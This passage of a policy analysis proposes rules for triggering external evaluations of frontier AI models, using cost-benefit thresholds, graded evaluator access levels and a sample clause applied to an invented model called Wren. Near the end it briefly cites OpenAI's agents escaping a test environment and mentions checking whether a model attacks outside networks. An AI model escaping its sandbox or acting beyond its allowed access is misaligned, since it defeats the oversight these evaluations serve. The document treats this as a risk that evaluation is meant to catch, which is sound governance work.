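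A rule that requires an evaluation only if a material increase is "likely", meaning more than 50% probable, sets the threshold at 25 times the break-even probability. A model with a 40% chance of a material increase would not be evaluated, although evaluating it would avert an expected $20 million of losses for $1 million. Wording such as "could" or "cannot rule out" is much closer to the right standard.

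The case for a stricter test depends on the effects of an evaluation beyond its direct cost. If evaluators are scarce, examining one model means neglecting another. If the evaluation delays a release, the developer loses sales and its customers wait.

| Costs included | *C* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation itself | $1 million | 2% |
| Also $4 million of losses that the same team could have averted elsewhere | $5 million | 10% |
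| Also $20 million from a delayed release | $25 million | 50% |

"Likely" becomes the right standard only when all three costs apply. Delay accounts for most of the total and is partly avoidable. Evaluators who work inside the company can test a model while training continues and need no new contract for each assessment. If this reduced *C* to $100,000, the break-even probability would be 0.2%.

The value of *r* depends on what the developer does with the findings. The Belfer Center found a specific public response to only 14% of significant findings. If an evaluation averts half the loss when the developer responds and none of it otherwise, a 14% response rate gives *r* = 0.07, and the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 14%. The true response rate is surely higher, since companies fix some problems without announcing it. A rule requiring developers to respond would make more evaluations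 worthwhile.

A developer that applies this rule to its own finances will evaluate too rarely. If it would bear only a tenth of the $100 million loss, its private break-even probability is 20%. Developers do bear some of the losses from incidents. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The calculation is little help for the worst harms. With a loss of $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a material increase that precisely. Nearly every frontier model would qualify for external evaluation, so evaluators would have to rank models by the loss they expect to avert per day of work, or accept a fixed schedule for the most capable ones.

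### Letting materiality decide how deep to go

A materiality test can also determine how thorough an evaluation should be. Charnock and colleagues match access to the size of a change, and define three levels that also set how much information evaluators receive.

| Level | What evaluators receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
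| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They treat the length of access as a further dimension, ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Longer evaluations let outsiders design their own tests and repeat failed ones, but take up more of the developer's staff time and may disrupt its release schedule.

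The break-even rule can show when each level of access is worth paying for. This example keeps the loss at $100 million and assumes that black-box evaluation averts 20% of it for $200,000, grey-box evaluation 50% for $1 million, and white-box evaluation 70% for $5 million. Black-box evaluation is worth the money once *p* exceeds 1%. Moving up to grey-box access averts another 30% of the loss for $800,000 more, which is worth it once *p* exceeds 2.7%. White-box access averts a further 20% of the loss for another $4 million, which is worth it once *p* exceeds 20%.

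Graded responses make mistakes less harmful than an all-or-nothing trigger does, because a model placed one level too low still gets some outside scrutiny. But evaluators should be able to move the model up a level if they find something odd.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead grades how much confidence an audit of a company can provide. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. The paper proposes that frontier developers generally start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

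Assurance levels depend mostly on how advanced a company is, so nobody has to judge whether its latest update is material. A rule could base the assurance level of a company's regular audit on how advanced the company is, and the access level for testing its model on the size of each change.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, but for now the tiers reflect how far a partnership has progressed more than how much harm the subject could cause. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Reuters reports that SecureBio is in this tier, although it is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

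### A combined clause

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends periodic assessment for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with event-triggered reviews for major changes and automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. An evaluation trigger could use a similar mixture. The following wording is only an illustration, and so are its numbers:

1. At least every six months, an independent evaluator must evaluate the developer's most capable model, whether released or not, and the environment in which the developer tests its models.
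2. An evaluation is also due when the developer gives a model a new tool for running code or acting on outside networks, removes an independent safeguard, opens a restricted model to the public, publishes a model's weights, or discovers a serious incident, including one during internal testing.
3. For any other new or changed model, an evaluation is due unless the developer shows the evaluator, with 95% confidence, that the score on every agreed test of dangerous capability has risen by less than 5 points since the last external evaluation.
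4. Evaluators receive at least black-box access if the measured rise is below 5 points, grey-box access if it is from 5 to 20 points, and white-box access if it is larger. Evaluations under paragraphs 1 and 2 require at least grey-box access. An evaluator may move up a level by giving written reasons.
5. Evaluations under paragraphs 2 and 3 must finish before the developer releases the model or change, or puts it into general use inside the company. After an incident, the evaluation must begin within five business days.
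6. The developer must record every change that it considers exempt, with the test results, and the evaluator may inspect these records without notice.

The schedule catches dangers that the list and the tests miss. Listed events work like the presumptions of materiality discussed earlier, except that the developer can't rebut them. Using the last external evaluation as the baseline prevents a series of small changes from going unevaluated. The evaluator also has to agree to the tests, because otherwise a developer could choose ones on which its model barely improves.

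Paragraph 1 would be a heavy burden for today's evaluators. If it applied to 12 developers, it would require 24 evaluations a year, while the British institute evaluated an average of about 15 models a year up to 2025. A yearly minimum would halve the number of required evaluations, but changes would wait twice as long to be evaluated.

### Three changes to one model

Suppose outsiders have fully evaluated the March version of Wren, the invented companion model. In April the company retrains it to write clearer prose. On a cyber test of 500 questions, the new version scores one point higher, and the two versions get different results on 15% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15 ÷ 500), or about 1.7 points, so the company can rule out a rise of more than about 3.8 points (1 + 1.645 × 1.7). If the other agreed tests give similar results, no evaluation is due. With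 only 200 questions, the same gain would have triggered an evaluation, so the company has an incentive under the clause to run a larger test.

In June the company gives Wren a web browser and a place to run code. Paragraph 2 lists both, so an evaluation is due before release, however little the scores change. The company can't avoid the evaluation by showing that Heron, its larger model, scores higher. Wren's cyber scores have risen 8 to 16 points since March, so the evaluators get grey-box access. They would mainly want to know whether Wren attacks outside networks when given the chance, which nobody could have tested in March.

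In the autumn the company trains a successor for its own engineers, with no plan to release it. It scores 82% on benchmark B, 25 points above the June version of Wren. A release-based trigger would not apply to this model. Under the combined clause, evaluators get white-box access and must finish before the company puts the model into general internal use.

But the company has to test the successor to learn that it scores 82%, and the model could escape during that test, as OpenAI's agents did. The scheduled check of the test environment might have found the weakness beforehand, or might have taken place five months earlier, before an engineer changed the network settings. Evaluators already working inside the company could check the settings on the day of the test.
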